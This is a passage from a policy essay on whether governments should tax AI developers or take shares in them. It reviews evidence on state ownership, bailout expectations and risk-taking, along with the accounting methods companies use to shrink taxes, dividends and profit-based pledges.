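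A developer that expects to survive whether or not a risk pays off has even less reason to think about tax. If OpenAI had earned an extra $100 million in 2026, it would have owed no more tax that year, but it would have had $100 million less in losses to deduct later. Losing another $20 million would have added $20 million to those losses. In both cases, its tax bill would change only after it became profitable, and 张 cites an internal forecast that this won't happen before 2029 or 2030. The corporate tax therefore gives OpenAI little reason to be more cautious or to move faster in most of its decisions.

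The tax matters more to a company near break-even with few past losses, because it would owe tax on a success and get no immediate refund on a failure. Anthropic may be approaching that position. Google, by contrast, can deduct a failed AI release from its advertising profits in the same year, which has the same effect as a full refund. Sanders's bill would require Google to split off its AI business, which would lose this advantage. A profit tax would then give the new company more reason to be careful, although that company would also have less of its own money to lose.

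A public stake could even reduce the value of a company's past losses as tax deductions. American law restricts the use of these losses when large shareholders' combined holdings rise by more than 50 percentage points within three years. If a levy gave the Treasury half of a company and another large investor then bought shares, the combined increase might exceed that threshold, and the restriction would apply unless Congress made an exception.

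Cash refunds would avoid these complications, but at a 30% tax rate the government would have owed OpenAI about $6.5 billion for the first half of 2026.

### From small tax changes to large levies

Ljungqvist and colleagues warn that companies might respond differently to tax changes larger than those they studied. Dean Baker's proposal to replace the corporate tax with public shareholdings would remove a 21% tax. If each percentage point of that cut had the effect the researchers found among companies with little debt, earnings volatility would more than double. An increase that large is a reason to distrust the extrapolation. A large levy could also change decisions that small tax changes did not affect, such as whether to build a data centre.

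AI developers are also unlike the average company in the state study, which was about 20 years old and had $1.8 billion in assets. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz, so lenders may have little power to restrain it. But it has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, and may have to pay much of that even if its products fail. These commitments could make its managers more cautious, or make them hurry to bring in revenue.

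Earnings volatility is a poor measure of accident risk. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any quarter. Over three years, almost 99 in 100 companies with such a model would have no disaster, and their earnings could look as steady as those of a safe company. Their earnings might look even steadier if they had skipped expensive tests and started selling sooner. After a disaster, a company's accounts would show only the damage that it paid for or that drove away customers. A higher tax might therefore lead a developer to drop a speculative product but give it no reason to delay an unsafe one that sells well.

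## Are companies with a state shareholder more careful?

A profit tax leaves the decision about an unsafe but profitable model to the developer's private owners. A state that holds shares can take part in that decision, but people disagree about whether it would make the company more careful.

A state shareholder could make a company more careful. A politician gains little from a company's great success but may lose an election over a factory closure, so the state may prefer plans that keep jobs and profits steady. It may also vote against plans that would hurt outsiders, because many of them are voters. But state ownership could also encourage risk-taking, because governments find it hard to let their own companies fail, and managers and lenders who expect a rescue can gamble with public money. A state that shares in a company's profits may also go easy on it when it breaks the rules.

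### What an expected rescue does

In the earlier example, a 30% public stake left all the owners indifferent between the two releases, which were both worth $28 million to the private owners and $12 million to the public. Suppose everyone now expects the state to cover the $20 million loss if the fast release fails. That release is then worth

½ × $70 million + ½ × $0 = $35 million to the private owners, and

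½ × $30 million + ½ × (−$20 million) = $5 million to the state.

The private owners would now choose the fast release at any chance of success above 40%. The state would want a chance of at least 64%, close to the two in three that society would need, because it pays the full cost of a failure and receives only 30% of the gains from a success. The prospect of paying for a rescue therefore gives the state a good reason to be careful, but it needs enough votes to insist on caution, because otherwise the prospect of a rescue only makes the private owners bolder.

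### Companies that governments have partly sold

The best evidence that state owners reduce risk comes from privatization. *Corporate Risk-Taking in Privatized Firms* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2011) studies 190 non-financial companies that 36 countries privatized between 1980 and 2004. Many of the sales were partial, and governments still held 41% of the shares on average. The paper measures risk much as Ljungqvist and colleagues did, but over four years instead of three.

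After allowing for size, debt, growth, industry and country, profit varied by about 4.1% of assets where the state held 13% of the shares and by 2.6%, more than a third less, where it held 65%. Variation was lower by a similar amount when the state kept a majority of the shares, and when a current or former politician sat on the board. Foreign shareholding was associated with more risk. The journal version, *The role of state and foreign owners in corporate risk-taking* (Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar, 2013), doubled the sample to 381 companies in 57 countries and found the same pattern.

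These differences are much larger than the effect of the average tax increase in American states. But the tax study followed companies before and after a change they hadn't chosen, whereas governments choose which shares to keep and may hold on to businesses that were steady anyway. Utilities made up 28% of the 2011 sample, and controlling for industry removes only part of this problem.

Boubakri and colleagues' explanations for the caution also have little to do with safety. State owners want to protect employment and wages, and they appoint managers who are good at dealing with politicians. In the 2011 version, the link between state ownership and caution was stronger in countries where governments were more likely to seize private wealth. The researchers compare this to a progressive tax on high earnings, because the other owners have less reason to take risks in pursuit of very high profits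 if the state is likely to take some of them. A windfall clause could discourage risk-taking in the same way without the state seizing anything.

### Banks and the expectation of rescue

Studies of banks mostly find that those with a state shareholder are less careful. Rating agencies used to give large European banks two ratings. The issuer rating measured how likely a bank was to default, counting any outside help it might get, and the individual rating measured the bank's condition without that help. *The impact of government ownership on bank risk* (Iannotta, Nocera and Sironi, 2013) used the gap between the two to separate the bank's own risk from the state's protection. It covered 210 banks in 16 countries from 2000 to 2009, according to Bocconi University's *Why Should European Governments Privatize Public Banks*.

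Iannotta and colleagues found that government-owned banks had better issuer ratings than private banks but worse individual ratings, meaning that the people who lent to them were safer but the banks themselves were in worse shape. Government-owned banks held less capital, earned less and set aside more for bad loans. The researchers found signs that this reflected political lending rather than support for worthwhile projects that private banks had turned down. Risk at government-owned banks rose in election years and stayed higher for the next two years.

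*Post-Privatization State Ownership and Bank Risk-Taking* (Boubakri, El Ghoul and colleagues, 2019), which has the same lead researcher as the privatization study, links state ownership of banks to "soft budget constraints", the economists' term for a manager's belief that somebody else will cover the losses. This link was stronger during the global financial crisis, when rescues were widely discussed, and good regulation weakened it.

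The American bank rescue of 2008 and 2009 is a cleaner test, because some banks asked for help and didn't get it. The Treasury put $205 billion into banks, mostly in exchange for preferred shares with almost no voting rights. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) compared banks that regulators approved for the money with similar banks that they refused. The approved banks then made riskier mortgage and corporate loans and moved money from safe assets, such as Treasury bonds, into riskier securities. Their default risk rose by 21.4% relative to the refused banks.

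Some banks won approval but never took the money, and their risk rose by about as much. Neither the cash nor its conditions can explain that increase. Duchin and Sosyura think the most likely reason is that approval led banks to believe the state would probably protect them again. To test whether the Treasury had instead picked banks that were heading for trouble anyway, they also looked at approvals they could trace to a bank's local ties with members of the House finance committees, and got similar results. Esade's *Risky business* describes a later study by Del Viva and colleagues, covering 1980 to 2014, which also concludes that rescues encourage risk-taking.

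A developer might read a public shareholding in the same way. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from bailing out a failing company, but a later Congress could still rescue it, and the public would own half the company by then. Even OpenAI's proposed gift of 5% might persuade lenders that the government wouldn't let the company collapse. The effect should be weaker than in banking, because banks run mainly on borrowed money, while AI developers have raised a great deal from shareholders. But developers also make long-term commitments to buy computing power, and their suppliers might accept larger ones if they expected a rescue.

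The approved banks also looked safer to regulators. Their capital ratios improved by 13.6% relative to the refused banks, because they took the extra risk within asset categories that the rules treated alike. A developer could do something similar by passing every required test while accepting risks that nobody tests for.

### Small stakes

China offers the most evidence on the effect of small, non-controlling stakes such as 5%, which state investors there have bought in many private companies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can the Reverse Mixed Reform Improve the Level of Risk-Taking*, studied 9,046 yearly observations of listed private companies, in which the average state holding was 2.5%. Their estimates imply that a 10% holding raises the volatility of profits by about 8% of its average level. If the state also appoints a tenth of the directors, supervisors and managers, the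 increase is about 23%.

Chen and colleagues welcome the extra risk because they think Chinese managers are too timid. They argue that banks lend more to a company when the state implicitly guarantees its debts, and that state shareholders push managers to pursue profitable projects. Both explanations are plausible, but state investors may also have picked companies that were already ambitious. To address this, the researchers used the number of ports near a company to predict whether it would have a state shareholder. This isn't very convincing, because ports can also affect a company's profits through trade.

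*Does State‐Owned Capital Matter for Strategic Change?* (2026) covers the same stock markets over the same years and argues that state stakes make private companies less likely to change their strategy. The two results may be compatible, because a company that borrows more to expand its existing business would keep its strategy and still have more volatile profits. In AI, this might mean spending more on training ever larger versions of the same kind of model.

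Neither study measures harm to outsiders. *State capital participation and corporate environmental engagement* comes closer, with data on 2,741 privately controlled Chinese companies from 2009 to 2021. Companies with a state shareholder spent more on environmental protection, by about 20% of the average amount. They also had lower toxic emissions, and their environmental record got worse after state shareholders left. These other findings are needed because the spending figure includes sewage charges, which a dirtier company might also pay. The study attributes the results to easier access to money and closer attention from journalists and analysts.

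This is the most encouraging result for supporters of public stakes in AI, because the state improved conduct without controlling the company. It may not carry over to AI, because the Chinese government had made pollution a political priority, and journalists can report on a dirty river more easily than on a test a developer skipped.

Evidence on sovereign wealth funds, which often hold small stakes in companies abroad, is mixed. The University at Buffalo (2015) describes a study of 1,018 such investments between 1980 and 2012, which found that companies' operating performance weakened after most investments, but not after those by Norway's fund. Alqumaizi (2025) looked at 1,360 companies from 2018 to 2022 and found that fund ownership generally made them more stable. Active owners such as New Zealand's fund also raised profitability, while passive ones such as Norway's made little difference.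 *The toxic triangle of state, stake, and institution* reports that larger holdings by 68 funds were associated with greater risk to companies' reputations from environmental, social and governance issues. This might reflect media attention as much as the companies' behaviour, because scandals attract more coverage when a foreign government owns part of the company.

### When the owner also enforces the rules

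American pollution law applies to both public and private facilities, so researchers can test whether governments treat their own more gently. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared thousands of power plants, hospitals and water utilities. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break clean air rules and 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). They were also 20% less likely to be fined when they broke the rules. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones.

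Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is that a public utility has to ask voters or councils for the money to comply, and that a regulator suffers politically for punishing another part of government. But Earnhart and Jacobson's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* found that some government-owned wastewater plants had fewer violations than private ones, and that government-owned plants mostly responded more strongly to enforcement.

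Governments own these facilities outright, and a partial stake creates different incentives. If a state owns all of a utility, a fine mostly moves money from one public budget to another. If it owns 30% of a developer and fines it $10 million, the state's shares lose about $3 million in value while the treasury gains $10 million. A one-month delay that costs the developer $10 million also costs the state $3 million, but brings the treasury nothing. A state that considered only money would therefore readily fine the developer but hesitate to delay a release. For dangerous models it should prefer the delay, because a fine comes after the harm.

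### Volkswagen

The German state of Lower Saxony holds about 12% of Volkswagen's capital but 20% of the votes. Major decisions need more than 80% of the votes, so the state can block them. It also appoints two members of the supervisory board, usually including its premier.

None of this prevented the diesel scandal. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy, and California and US federal regulators, who had no stake in the company, made Volkswagen admit the cheating in September 2015.

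There is no public evidence that Lower Saxony's representatives knew about the software. Supervisory boards rarely see engineering details, so a public director at an AI developer might also miss a manipulated safety test. The conflict of interest became clearer after the scandal broke, when the premier, Stephan Weil, let Volkswagen review a speech about the scandal before he gave it to the state parliament in October 2015. He later said that Volkswagen had only checked the legal and factual points.

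But in 2018 prosecutors in Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1 billion. The state received the money and bore only about €120 million of the cost through its shares, so it stood to gain financially from enforcement. Companies without a state shareholder also had diesel scandals. Fiat Chrysler, for example, paid about $800 million in 2019 to settle American claims over its diesel vehicles. The Volkswagen case therefore shows only that Lower Saxony's blocking minority and two board seats were not enough to stop the cheating, not that public ownership caused it.

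### Norway

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Sanders use Norway as their main warning. They argue that its wealth fund's holdings in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on them has held back climate policy. They make the same criticism of American public pension funds, whose legal duty to earn money outweighs any wish to use their shares for the public good.

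The magazine Prospect gives some support to the argument about dependence. Norway has promised to develop its fossil fuel industry, not dismantle it, and still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. But a good deal of evidence counts against the argument. Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991, almost all the new cars sold there are electric, and the wealth fund has sold its shares in many coal companies. These policies mostly limit what Norwegians burn at home, though, and the country has been much less willing to limit its exports.

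It is also doubtful that the fund's shares explain this. The fund can't invest in Norwegian companies. The government earns its oil money mainly from a 78% tax on oil profits, direct stakes in oil fields, and a 67% stake in the oil company Equinor that it holds outside the fund. If Norway sold every oil share in the fund, the tax alone would still give the government a strong interest in new drilling. Norway is therefore a weaker argument for taxing AI companies instead of owning them.

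### Intel and the attempt to keep owner and regulator apart

In August 2025, the American government converted $8.9 billion of grants to Intel into about 433 million new shares at $20.47 each, for a stake of almost 10%. It took no board seat or special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant for another 5% of the shares, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. Intel's shares traded at about $37 at the end of 2025, which made the government's stake worth roughly $16 billion.

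These terms protect Intel from political interference, but under them the state also gives up most of its power to object. If an AI developer received the same terms, the government would normally have to support the board's plans, including a plan to release a model quickly. The government would share in the gains but have no more influence over the release than a small investor.

The deal drew criticism across the political spectrum. Avi-Yonah recounts that Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran the chip subsidy programme under President Biden, asked whether officials who set chip policy would act as "national stewards or as corporate shareholders". They also thought that turning grants into shares would put Intel at a disadvantage, because its rivals receive subsidies without giving up shares. Avi-Yonah finds some of the criticism exaggerated. He argues that the chip market was hardly free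 to begin with, because Taiwan has supported Intel's main competitor, TSMC, since its founding.

*AI*, the American Action Forum's paper on government stakes in the industry, extends the criticism to AI developers, warning that a developer could use the government's director to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. It also warns that businesses might choose an AI tool for its developer's political connections instead of its quality. The government would also have representatives on the boards of rival companies, and they would have reason to manage the whole industry rather than make any one company compete harder. American law bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors for much the same reason.

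The think tank expects the state to push for higher returns and to slow innovation. Only the pressure for returns makes a careless release more likely. People who want AI development to slow down might see slower innovation as a benefit.

Supporters of public stakes reply that good rules can separate the government's role as owner from its role as regulator. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue, according to Avi-Yonah, that a stake created by Congress would be more transparent than the Intel deal and subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Sanders would give the voting rights on the government's shares to an independent commission. Other governments already hold many of their stakes through public financial institutions, such as state development banks. These institutions handled 4.5% of the equity programmes that Global Trade Alert counted between 2009 and 2019, and a third of those after 2020.

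The Hoover Institution, an American research centre, considers Canada's public pension fund the clearest example of how to protect a fund from political pressure. The fund's board, not the government, appoints the managers and sets investment policy, and politicians can't change its rules without broad agreement among the provinces. But the institution warns that such protections only reduce political pressure, and notes that Norway's parliament still argues over which companies its fund should exclude.

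However, the more a government keeps politics out of its shareholding, the more it also removes the public's reasons for caution. The Canadian fund's job is to earn good returns for pensioners, so its managers have little more reason than private investors to vote against a profitable but dangerous release. Sanders's commission tries to avoid this by giving its members goals such as public safety, but it separates only the people who vote the shares from the people who regulate. Congress, which writes the safety laws, would still spend the payout.

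Non-voting shares, as in Dean Baker's proposal, would keep officials out of the boardroom, but the state would still profit when the company did. They also would not remove the expectation that the state would rescue the company. The preferred shares that the Treasury bought in 2008 carried almost no voting rights, and the banks approved for the money still took more risk.

### Would a state vote for caution?

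The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the state sometimes wants less caution than the developer does, whereas the argument for voting shares has so far assumed that it wants more. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

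Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

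The government was a customer in this dispute, not a shareholder, and customers usually want fewer restrictions. The dispute also concerned how the military may use a model, not how much testing it needs before release. On testing, the same administration has asked developers for a voluntary 30-day review. A state can evidently be stricter than a developer about one danger and more relaxed about another, particularly when its own armed forces want the product.

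The government could have put much more pressure on Anthropic to drop its limits if it had held half of the company's votes and board seats. The independent commission in Sanders's bill might have resisted, but the president would choose its members, and most of them could belong to the president's party. A golden share that only let the state veto releases would have been less useful to the Pentagon, because a veto can't make a company remove a safeguard.

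## Which claims can a company shrink through its accounts?

Every kind of public share except a golden share, which brings in no money, depends on figures that the company reports. A company may therefore be able to pay less by changing those figures without changing its business.

Large companies calculate both a book profit, which they report to shareholders under accounting standards, and a taxable profit, which they report to the tax authorities under tax law. *Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes* (Richmond, 2024) found that book profit was higher than taxable profit at 85% of a sample of 845 large American companies in 1985. In 2017 Amazon reported a profit of $5.6 billion and paid no federal income tax.

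Much of this gap is legal and intended, because Congress uses early deductions and tax credits to encourage investment. But Desai studied the gap as it widened in the late 1990s and could not explain $154.4 billion of it with such rules, an amount equal to about a third of all taxable profit. The pattern looked more like growing use of tax shelters.

### How a developer could lower its taxable profit

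A company can move an AI model to another country without moving a single chip, because only the legal rights have to change hands. Suppose an American developer sells the foreign rights to a new model to its own affiliate, in a country with a 5% tax, for $2 billion. The rights later earn $10 billion. If the developer had kept them, it would have owed 21% of $10 billion, or $2.1 billion. After the sale, the group owes

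21% × $2 billion + 5% × $8 billion = $820 million.

The real saving would be smaller, because the United States also taxes some of its companies' foreign profits, though at a lower rate. To challenge the sale, the tax authority would have to show that the model was worth more than $2 billion, which is hard because developers almost never sell their best models to outsiders.

Affiliates can also charge each other the wrong price. If the foreign affiliate runs the model in its parent's American data centre and pays $1 billion for computing that would cost an outsider $1.5 billion, another $500 million of profit moves abroad and the group saves $80 million. Computing has a market price, so an inspector could probably spot this more easily than an underpriced sale of the model.

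The timing of deductions matters most to companies that are building quickly. A developer that buys $10 billion of chips might deduct the whole cost from this year's taxable profit but spread it evenly over five years in its book profit. Its taxable profit this year would then be $8 billion lower than its book profit, which at a 21% tax rate postpones $1.68 billion of tax. The company owes this tax later, unless it keeps buying more chips. National Taxpayers Union's *Corporate investment is undermined by tax rules* gives Meta as an example. Meta's immediate deductions for research and data centres lower its taxes now, and the company expects more such savings as its investment grows.

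None of this hurts the company's shareholders. The accounts they receive combine all the affiliates, so a sale from one to another doesn't change the group's profit before tax, and the shareholders benefit from the tax saving.

### Can a company cheat only the government?

Dean Baker would replace the corporate tax with non-voting shares because, he argues, a company could then cheat the government only if its managers also cheated their shareholders. In the Los Angeles Times in 2017, he called that "outright theft", which, unlike tax avoidance, sends people to jail.

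He is right about the methods above. A government with 21% of the parent company also indirectly owns 21% of any affiliate that the parent owns outright, so moving the model to such an affiliate abroad doesn't reduce the government's share. But his argument holds only if the other shareholders lose whenever the government does, and sometimes they gain.

Pay is the simplest way to shrink what the government gets from its shares. Suppose the government owns 21% of a company and the few founders who run it own the rest. If the company pays out $100 million as a dividend, the founders get $79 million and the government gets $21 million. If it pays the founders the same money as bonuses, they get all of it. Baker suggests that unlisted companies could choose between giving up shares and paying a higher tax, but founders who planned to pay themselves this way would choose to give up shares.

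In a listed company, outside shareholders would probably object to such bonuses. They object less to pay in shares, which also reduces the government's percentage stake. O'Keefe and colleagues note that options from 2005 let Mark Zuckerberg buy 60 million Facebook shares in 2012 for 6 cents each, when they traded at $34.03. Other shareholders may think a founder is worth that much, but a government with non-voting shares would bear its part of the cost without having a say.

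A company can cheat the government alone by selling new shares cheaply to its other shareholders. Suppose a company has a billion shares worth $100 each, and the government owns 21% of them. The company sells its private shareholders another 100 million shares at $50 each. It is now worth $105 billion, and each of its 1.1 billion shares is worth about $95.45. The government has lost about $950 million, and the private shareholders have gained the same amount, net of the fall in the value of their old shares. Baker wants the government's shares to get equal treatment in dividends, buybacks and takeovers. His scheme would need the same rule for new shares, and the government would need cash to buy its portion.

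A company can also pay no dividend. That treats all shareholders alike, and the government loses nothing in the long run if the company invests the money well. But private owners who need cash can sell some shares or borrow against them, while a government fund that isn't allowed to do either has to wait for a dividend.

Finally, insiders can move value to a company they own themselves. This hurts the other shareholders, as Baker says, but whether that stops the insiders depends on how well those shareholders can defend themselves.

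### What tax inspectors do for other shareholders

In the late 1990s, the Russian oil company Sibneft sold oil from its production subsidiary for $2.20 a barrel. Oil sold for about $7.20 in Russia and $13.50 abroad, after taxes and export costs. Most of Sibneft's exports went through a trading company linked to Roman Abramovich, who reportedly controlled Sibneft. The trading company kept the difference, so the sales cheated both the state and Sibneft's outside shareholders. Sibneft paid 2.6% of its profit in tax, although the official rate was 30%.

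*Theft and Taxes* (Desai, Dyck and Zingales, 2007) uses cases like this to argue that the state is in effect a minority shareholder in nearly every company, and that its tax inspectors can protect the other minority shareholders. The version circulated in 2004 describes how the tax police raided Sibneft's offices after Vladimir Putin's election in 2000. Sibneft stopped selling through Abramovich's trading company and bought two other intermediaries, with $300 million in yearly profits, for $1,800 of its own shares. Its tax rate rose to 10.4%. It also paid its first dividends, including nearly $1 billion in 2001, equal to 67% of the company's total value before the crackdown.

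Evidence from one company is weak, so the researchers also measured how much more investors paid for voting shares than for non-voting ones. This premium is a rough measure of how much people in control can take for themselves. It fell by 7.8 percentage points among companies whose shares traded throughout the period, and the whole fall was in oil, gas and mining, the industries that the inspectors had targeted. Oil companies that had avoided the most tax also gained the most when the government announced new enforcement, though the first test of this had only nine observations.

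Their model explains why taxes can make theft either better or worse. Insiders who own half of a company get 50 cents from each dollar they leave in it and a full dollar from each one they divert. A 30% tax cuts the 50 cents to 35, which makes diversion more tempting. But inspectors make it more dangerous. The portion of profit that insiders divert is

(1 − λ(1 − t)) ÷ (γ + α),

where λ is the insiders' share of the company, t is the tax rate, γ is how costly courts and other shareholders make diversion, and α is the cost that tax inspectors add. If λ is a half and γ is 1, the model gives these results for every $100 of profit:

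| | Insiders divert | State receives | Other shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $50.00 | $0 | $25.00 |
| 30% tax, no inspectors | $65.00 | $10.50 | $12.25 |
| 30% tax, inspectors double the cost of diversion | $32.50 | $20.25 | $23.63 |
| 30% tax, inspectors raise the cost to 2.5 times | $26.00 | $22.20 | $25.90 |
| State holds 30% of the shares, no inspectors | $65.00 | $10.50 | $12.25 |

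With good enough inspectors, the other shareholders end up with more than they had without the tax, but only if insiders would otherwise steal a lot. If insiders would have diverted just a tenth of the profit, the other shareholders would get $45 without the tax and at most $35 with it.

The last line applies the model to Baker's proposal. A public shareholding gives insiders the same temptation as a tax of the same size, because both leave them with 35 cents of each dollar. Baker counts lower enforcement costs as an advantage of his scheme, since companies that gave up shares would need few inspectors. But the other shareholders and the state rely on inspectors for protection, so a government that took shares instead of taxes should probably keep auditing.

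### When the tax collector controls the company

In China the state often controls listed companies and also taxes them. If it owns 60% of a company that pays an extra 100 yuan in tax, the state collects 100 yuan but loses 60 as a shareholder. Its net gain of 40 yuan comes from the private shareholders.

In *Agency costs and tax planning when the government is a major Shareholder*, Bradshaw, Liao and Ma (2019) found that Chinese state-controlled companies avoid less tax than private ones. Their 2014 draft, *Ownership Structure and Tax Avoidance*, covers 2,054 companies from 1999 to 2012. State-controlled companies paid about one percentage point more of their profit in tax than private ones. On total profits of 6.2 trillion yuan, that came to about 62 billion yuan, or $10 billion.

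The difference disappeared when the state sold control of a company. It was largest in the years when managers had their three-yearly evaluations, and managers whose companies paid more tax were more likely to be promoted. Private shareholders don't seem to have benefited. Companies with unexpectedly high taxes had lower share returns and received no more government grants than others.

So the state can also cheat its fellow shareholders, which Baker doesn't consider. His scheme would prevent this method by abolishing the corporate tax. Senator Sanders's fund would be closer to the Chinese case, with half the votes and a corporate tax still in place. Chinese companies paid few dividends in those years and the state could rarely sell its shares, so tax was one of the easiest ways to get money out. A fund that owned half of several AI developers might have the same problem. But it could also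 vote against moving a model to a tax haven. And a one-point difference is small next to the gap between 21% and what some American companies pay.

### Taxing the profit that shareholders see

Managers usually want to show investors a high profit and the tax authorities a low one. These aims conflict under a tax on book profit, which the United States has tried twice.

From 1987 to 1989, companies that paid little ordinary tax owed a tax of about 10% of the amount by which their book profit exceeded their taxable profit. Early studies found that companies changed their accounts to avoid it. Gramlich found that their accounting choices raised book profit in 1986, the last year before the tax, and lowered it in 1987. Dhaliwal and Wang, in *The effect of book income adjustment in the 1986 alternative minimum tax*, also found that companies shifted items between years.

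Richmond thinks much of this apparent effect was not real. Researchers identified the affected companies by their unusually low tax rates before 1987. Such rates tend to move back towards normal, so the gap between these companies' book and taxable profits would have narrowed even without the tax. Richmond made the same comparison for earlier years, before the tax existed, and found similar narrowing. Without a correction for this, a 10% tax appears to have reduced book profit by about 16%. With the correction, the estimated effect is close to zero, although a fall of up to about 6% remains possible.

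Companies apparently valued reporting a high profit more than saving tax. Those that did seem to avoid the tax tended to have managers with less reason to impress investors, for example because little of their pay depended on results. But every company in the sample was profitable every year from 1981 to 1992, so the finding may not apply to an AI developer whose investors already expect large losses.

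Since 2023, companies with average profits above $1 billion have had to pay tax of at least 15% of their adjusted book profit. Gravelle (2023) points out in *The 15% Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* that several of the adjustments, such as those for depreciation and past losses, bring the figure back towards taxable profit.

The corporate alternative minimum tax (CAMT) has raised far less than Congress expected. *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes* (Andrew Belnap and Jeffrey Hoopes, Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that only 15 listed companies said in their filings for 2024 that they had paid it. Five of them paid a total of $572 million, while the forecast for all companies that year was more than $34 billion. In a survey of about 60 corporate tax specialists, 60% said the tax had not changed their companies' tax planning, and more said it had increased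 planning than decreased it.

*Lowering Profits Seen as Tactic to Ease New US 15% Corporate Tax* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) describes reporting lower profits as a possible way for companies to reduce what they owe under the 15% minimum tax, but no published study appears to have tested whether they do this. Low revenue from the tax doesn't prove that they do. A research project on the question, *Behavioral and Reporting Effects of the Inflation Reduction Act's Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax*, has approval to use government data.

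Companies have also reduced the minimum tax by asking for changes to it. A 2025 law let them take large catch-up deductions for past research, but some found that these deductions would make them liable for the minimum tax. In February 2026 the Treasury issued relief that companies had requested, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Treasury Addresses How R&D Move, Corporate Book Tax Interact* (2026). Accounting Today's *IRS grants tech, pharma a tax break boost from Trump deduction* reports that Democrats objected that the tax had been working as intended.

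### What counts as profit under a pledge

A windfall clause depends on the definition of profit that the company and the recipient write into their contract. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could evade the clause through loopholes or "strategic accounting practices", but think careful drafting and monitoring would solve part of the problem.

Their illustrative rates give a company a strong reason to spread its profit over time. With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earned $2 trillion in one year and nothing in the next would owe $170.8 billion. If it reported $1 trillion in each year, it would stay below the 20% band and owe

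2 × 1% × ($1,000 billion − $120 billion) = $17.6 billion.

The company could save about 90% of its pledge by delaying half its profit for a year, and its shareholders would welcome the saving. Splitting the company into two halves with the same owners would have a similar effect. The clause covers subsidiaries, but the two halves would not be each other's subsidiaries unless the contract treated them that way. Basing the pledge on average profit over several years would close the first gap, and a rule for split companies would close the second.

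Even honest accounts can give a misleading profit figure. If a pledge were based on reported net profit, a non-cash accounting adjustment like Anthropic's in the first half of 2026 could cancel out $72.4 billion of real earnings.

A profit cap gives investors even more reason to look for another way to take money out. Once they reach the cap, they get nothing from another dollar of profit. But an investor that also sells the company computing power could still collect that whole dollar by charging more for the computing power.

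### Why film stars and Microsoft prefer revenue

Film studios have long offered writers and actors a share of "net profit", as the contract defines it. Suppose a film brings a studio $200 million. The studio takes a distribution fee of 30%, or $60 million. It deducts $60 million for production plus 15% for overheads, $50 million for advertising plus 10% for overheads, and $16 million in interest:

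$200 million − $60 million − $69 million − $55 million − $16 million = $0.

A star with 5% of revenue gets $10 million, while a writer with 5% of net profit gets nothing, even though the $74 million deducted for the fee and overheads went to the studio itself.

The humorist Art Buchwald sued Paramount over a contract like this for *Coming to America*. The film took about $288 million in cinemas, but Paramount calculated that it had made no net profit. In 1990 a California judge ruled that parts of the formula were unconscionable, including overhead charges that bore no relation to actual costs. But most people in the industry know that "net profit" doesn't mean profit in the ordinary sense, and those with enough bargaining power ask for a share of revenue instead.

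Microsoft has a claim on OpenAI's revenue rather than its profit. Under terms the companies announced in April 2026, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, according to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* puts the percentage at 20%. At that rate, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $2.6 billion, whereas a 20% share of profit would have paid nothing because OpenAI made no profit that year.

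The new terms also mean that the payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence, which would be even harder to agree on than profit. If the cap counts only payments from now on, OpenAI will reach it after another $190 billion of revenue, and Microsoft would then have to rely on its shares in OpenAI and its sales to the company.

Prior (2026) reports that Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. Microsoft doesn't disclose how much profit it made on its sales to OpenAI. A public fund with 5% of OpenAI would therefore have reason to ask about Microsoft's charges as well as dividends. If Microsoft, which owns about 27%, overcharged OpenAI by $1 billion for computing, it would gain $1 billion as a supplier and lose $270 million as a shareholder. The fund would lose $50 million. There is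 no public evidence of overcharging, but equal dividends wouldn't prevent it.

A claim on revenue has the same drawbacks as a token tax, and companies can still shrink revenue somewhat through their accounts. For example, a company that sells an AI model and cloud storage for a single price can attribute most of the price to the storage.

### Does opacity hide safety problems too?

| Claim | What the company can still do | Who has a reason to object |
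|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | Move models abroad, adjust prices between affiliates, deduct costs early | The tax authority |
| Tax on book profit | Report less profit, lobby for exemptions | Investors, if reported profit falls |
| Shares | Withhold dividends, issue cheap shares, raise pay, trade with insiders' companies | Other shareholders, if they lose as well |
| Pledge or profit cap | Delay profit, split the company, redefine profit | The recipient, if it can see the accounts |
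| Share of revenue | Bundle products, use the model in-house | Whoever collects the money |

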